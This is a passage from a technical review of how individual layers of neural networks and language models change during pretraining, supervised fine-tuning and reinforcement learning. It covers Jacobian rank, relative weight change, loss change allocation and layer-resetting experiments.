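Their intervention supports a different explanation, based on non-normal matrices, which can stretch some changes strongly even when their eigenvalues are modest. For example, the map that turns (x, y) into (x + 5y, y) has two eigenvalues of 1 but turns (0, 1) into (5, 1), which is about five times as long. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normal part of every layer's Jacobian and kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank of Llama's full chain rose from 7.1 to 45.4. The trained OLMo and Gemma models changed by similar factors, while the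 untrained OLMo barely changed.

Early layers in the trained models are the most non-normal, which fits the steeper narrowing there. But the intervention changed all layers at once, so it doesn't show that the early layers cause most of the narrowing. Changing one layer at a time would test this.

The Jacobians also leave out the effect of the query and key matrices, because Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on a single token. That token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1, whatever those matrices contain. The narrowing at early layers is therefore not a direct result of Liu's wave, which is in the query and key matrices. The narrowing also doesn't establish an order of learning, because only OLMo was followed during training, and only at steps 0, 471,000 and 1.41 million.

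Jacobians can narrow early while representations compress late. RankMe measures how the vectors for different inputs are spread out, and the Jacobian measures how the output responds when one input changes slightly. If a layer adds the same very large vector to every input, RankMe falls close to 1, but the layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix, which preserves every small change in full.

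## How far each layer moves and whether the movement matters

Training moves the weights of every layer away from their random starting values. If W₀ is a layer's weight matrix at the start and Wₜ is the same matrix at step t, its absolute change is ‖Wₜ − W₀‖ and its relative change is

‖Wₜ − W₀‖ / ‖W₀‖

Absolute and relative weight change can rank layers differently. Suppose an early layer's weights have a norm of 10 and move by 1, while a late layer's have a norm of 2 and move by 0.6. The early layer moved further, but it changed by 10%, compared with 30% for the late layer.

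Each measure also depends on things other than learning. If every weight changes by the same amount, a matrix with four times as many weights shows twice the absolute change. Relative change avoids that problem, but it becomes very large for a matrix that starts close to zero.

The training method can also change which layers move most. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) trained a small convolutional network for 40 passes through its data. With backpropagation, the three convolutional layers changed by 29.4%, 90.4% and 119.2%, from first to last. With predictive coding, an alternative to backpropagation, the layers started from the same weights and changed by 2.1%, 7.2% and 0.0%. These figures come from a single random seed.

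Both measures also leave out the path the weights take during training. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* found that in some residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, the weights were further from their starting values after the first pass through the data than at the end of training. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss most of that early movement.

### Crediting each layer with its share of the fall in loss

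A weight can move a long way without improving the model. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced loss change allocation, which multiplies each weight's movement by its gradient. If gᵢ is the gradient of weight θᵢ over the whole training set, the change in loss during one step is approximately

L(θₜ₊₁) − L(θₜ) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ (θₜ₊₁,ᵢ − θₜ,ᵢ)

Each term in the sum is one weight's share of the change in loss. If two weights have gradients of 0 and −2 and move by 0.3 and 0.1, their shares are 0 and −0.2. The second weight accounts for the whole decrease in loss, although the first moved three times as far. A layer's contribution is the sum of its weights' shares over all the steps.

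In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent, Lan and colleagues found that changes to the first and last layers raised the loss overall, while changes to every other layer lowered it. Freezing the last layer at its random starting values lowered the final loss on both training and test images.

Although the last layer is next to the loss, its movement was not lowering the loss, possibly because the layer was reacting too late. The optimiser used momentum, which averages recent gradients, so each update relied on information that was about nine steps old. When this delay was reduced for the last layer alone, that layer began to lower the loss, and its neighbours contributed less.

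Lan and colleagues also identified the training steps at which each layer of a three-layer network for recognising handwritten digits contributed most to learning each digit. All three layers peaked on the same step an average of 9.4 times, compared with 0.4 times when the researchers randomly shifted each layer's record by up to two steps. So the layers learned together from one step to the next, but one layer could still do more of its learning in the first thousand steps and another in the next thousand.

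### Contributions in translation transformers

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, applied loss change allocation to transformers that translated between English and German. In the encoder, which reads the source sentence, the first and last layers contributed most to the change in loss. In the decoder, which writes the translation, contributions rose with depth.

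The decoder result concerns how much each layer contributed, not when, so it isn't evidence for a top-down order. Zhu and colleagues also divided training into intervals and found that higher layers generally contributed more in all of them. They took this as a sign that higher layers keep developing, in line with the bottom-up order that Raghu and colleagues found, but it fits other orders equally well. Suppose a late layer lowers the loss by 2 in the first half of training and by 1 in the second, while an early layer lowers it by 1 and then 0.5. The late layer contributes more in both halves, but each layer makes two thirds of its contribution in the first half.

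The formula also exaggerates the contribution of weights that overshoot, because it assumes that the gradient stays constant during a step. Suppose a weight with loss ½w² jumps from 1 to −0.9. Its gradient at the start is 1, so the formula gives a fall of 1.9, but the loss falls by only 0.095. For a weight that moves from 1 to 0.95, the error is about 3%.

Lan and colleagues corrected for this by also measuring the gradient at the midpoint and end of each step. Without the correction, the estimated fall in loss for their residual network was about 13 times the true one. Zhu and colleagues used the uncorrected formula, and estimated the gradients from small samples of the data to save computation. They checked the sampling on 10,000 sentences, and it gave nearly the same ranking of layers as the full data (a rank correlation of 0.905). This check doesn't test for overshooting. If the loss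 is flatter for early layers, as Chen and colleagues found in image classifiers, late layers overshoot more and the formula overstates their contribution. This could partly explain the rise with depth in the decoder.

The low contribution of the softmax matrix, which is next to the loss, is also hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues divided each group's contribution by its number of weights, and this matrix has a separate set of weights for every word in the vocabulary.

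*Early-stopping for Transformer model training* also used translation models when it found steadier spectral exponents in shallow layers. It compared layers in models with only two or three layers each in the encoder and decoder, using checkpoints 50 passes through the data apart, which is too far apart to show the early changes. In a six-layer model, the exponent for the value matrix in the encoder's first attention layer fell from 9.9 after the first pass to 2.4 after the 50th, then rose to 3.1 by the 200th. The finding that shallow layers are more stable therefore mostly describes later training.

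### Resetting one layer of a trained network

Undoing a layer's movement is a more direct test of whether it mattered. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer reset one layer of a trained network to its starting weights, left the others unchanged, and measured the error on test images without further training. They also tried replacing a layer's weights with new random ones.

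In a fully connected network for handwritten digits, giving any layer new random weights reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Resetting the first layer to its own starting weights also made the network fail, but resetting any later layer this way did little harm. The later layers had evidently adapted to the particular random weights they started with.

The damage from resetting a layer did not clearly depend on how far the layer had moved. For example, if a layer learns only to multiply all the class scores by five, its weights change by 400%, but the highest score stays the highest, so resetting the layer would not change any answers. Resetting it could still change the loss, which depends on the model's confidence, but the experiments measured only the share of wrong answers.

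The effect of resetting a layer varied with the network and the task. Wider networks were less sensitive to resetting their later layers, and networks trained on the harder CIFAR-10 images were more sensitive. In VGG networks, which are plain stacks of mostly convolutional layers, the sensitive layers were again near the input. In residual networks they were spread throughout the network, often where it changes the size of its representation.

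The next table gives error rates for residual networks in which the researchers reset, froze or removed blocks other than the first block of each stage. They reset one block at a time and averaged the results, but they froze or removed all of these blocks together from the start of training.

| Images | Layers | Ordinary network | One block reset | Blocks frozen | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
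| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 152 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ImageNet | 152 | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

Resetting one block of the 152-layer networks hardly mattered, but resetting all of these blocks at once in a trained deep network did serious damage. Freezing them from the start of training did much less harm because the other layers could learn to compensate, as they did when Kang froze layer 0 before grokking. So even if resetting one layer does little harm, the network may still need the group that layer belongs to.

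Resetting could also define the order of learning. A layer would count as ready at the earliest checkpoint from which its weights can be restored with the network still working normally. For the later layers of the digit network, that checkpoint is step 0, so they would count as ready before the first layer. This order looks top-down, but only because the later layers' starting weights were already good enough once the first layer had learned.

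### Similar experiments on language models

Several studies have disrupted single layers of language models, and the first layer is again often the most important. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, while deleting a middle layer did little damage. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial in its deletion experiment.

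Deleting a layer removes its starting weights as well as what it learned, so it is a different test from resetting. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) came closer to repeating the resetting test on image classifiers. It put new random weights in one layer of BERT, an older transformer that learns by filling in missing words, and then trained the model on a language task. Which layer was randomised made little difference to the results, except that randomising the first layer hurt performance at judging whether sentences are grammatical. But this was an easier test than the one on image classifiers, because the model could repair the damage during the later training.

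*Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to find names in text, then randomised weights without repairing them afterwards. Randomising the later layers barely affected accuracy, which the paper attributes to residual connections that carry information around the randomised weights.

None of these experiments returned a layer to its own starting weights. Pythia's public checkpoints include step 0, so the original test would be easy to repeat on those models. Measuring loss as well as accuracy would be best, since a language model has to assign good probabilities, not only choose the most likely word.

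### Supervised fine-tuning changes the last layers most

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a narrower set of data. Early studies used BERT. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi et al., 2020) found that fine-tuning mainly affected the top layers, but the pattern depended on the task. Learning to analyse the grammatical structure of sentences changed most of the model, while learning to answer questions about a passage involved much shallower changes. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) found that even the top layers kept much of their original form, with the correlation between their representations before and after fine-tuning staying above 0.5.

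Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) studied much larger models in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*. They trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. The weights again changed more towards the upper layers, near the output, but the amount of change correlated most strongly with the gain in accuracy about 60% of the way through the network.

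Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the same rise with depth. In OLMo2-13B, the absolute change in the attention weights rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last. They suggest that the training signal weakens on its way back from the output, which is the gradient-proximity explanation and has the same weaknesses. They also don't divide the change by the size of the original weights. If the last layer's weights were twice as large as the early layers', the relative change would be about the same in both.

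Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned only some layers at a time, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that add to them. They divided OLMo2-13B into ten equal parts and tested it on recognising toxic language. Accuracy was 45.0% when they trained only the first part, 47.7% for the fifth and 38.2% for the last. On school mathematics problems, training only an upper-middle part of OLMo2-7B gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% for training every layer. The layers that move most in ordinary fine-tuning were therefore among the least useful to train alone.

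They also swapped blocks of layers between the original and fine-tuned models, but the results are weak evidence about the layers' importance. On a general knowledge test, swapping the first or last fifth of OLMo2-13B's layers lowered accuracy by 0.001 or 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003.

### Reinforcement learning spreads its changes across depth

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a reward determines which ones training makes more likely. The resulting weight changes seem to be spread more evenly over the layers. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, tested seven algorithms and ten models. Only 5–30% of the weights changed appreciably, and nearly every weight matrix had a similarly small share of changed weights.

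The share of weights that change depends heavily on what counts as a change. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) ignored movements smaller than 0.00001 and found that 70–90% of the weights in most layers were unchanged. *PRISM* (2026) found that 5–6% of weights had moved by more than 1% of their value after 960 steps. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of the parameters in Qwen3-14B changed under both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. A lower threshold could explain much of the difference, since it could count even a movement of a millionth as a change.

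How far a layer moves can be a poor guide to how much it matters in reinforcement learning, as in supervised fine-tuning. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train versions of a 32-billion-parameter code model from the same starting point. Some versions were rewarded even for slow programs, others only for fast ones. Between two of the resulting models, the squared difference in weights was nearly uniform from layer 2 to layer 63. But layers 16–47 accounted for the difference in behaviour, and layers 24–31 alone accounted for about half of it.

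Measuring representations instead of weights can make the late layers seem to change most. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) selected a small set of LoRA parameters to train in Qwen2.5 models. Most of those parameters were in the lower layers, but the next-token predictions read from each layer changed most in the later layers. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) helps explain this, as it found that a layer's output changed mainly because small weight changes in earlier layers had added up and changed its input.

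After supervised fine-tuning of OLMo2-32B, Zhao and colleagues found that CKA between the original and fine-tuned models stayed above 0.98 until layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that cosine similarity in Gemma 3 1B fell from 0.996 at layer 7 to 0.960 at layer 22. Here too, part of both declines could come from changes in earlier layers.

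### Fine-tuning compared with training from scratch

Which layers change most during fine-tuning is weak evidence of which layers learn first when a model is trained from random weights, because fine-tuning starts from layers that already work. Suppose a model can already distinguish questions about people from questions about places, and fine-tuning teaches it to answer with the labels A and B. The last layers can learn the labels while the early layers stay almost the same. A model with random weights would also have to learn to distinguish the two types of question.

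The task differences that Merchant and colleagues found fit this account. When the existing features are enough for a task, only the top of the model has to adapt, and a task that needs different features changes more of the model.

The pattern of change also depends on the starting model. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. All five tended to change the same regions of the weight matrices. Earlier training had shaped those regions, whereas a model that starts from random weights has no such structure to guide its changes.

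Most of these studies also compare a model before and after fine-tuning, so they don't show when each layer changed. *PRISM* did track the weights during reinforcement learning. In one model, the attention weights had covered 80% of their final distance by step 400 of 960. But that figure combines the attention weights from all depths, so it doesn't show which layers changed first, even within fine-tuning.
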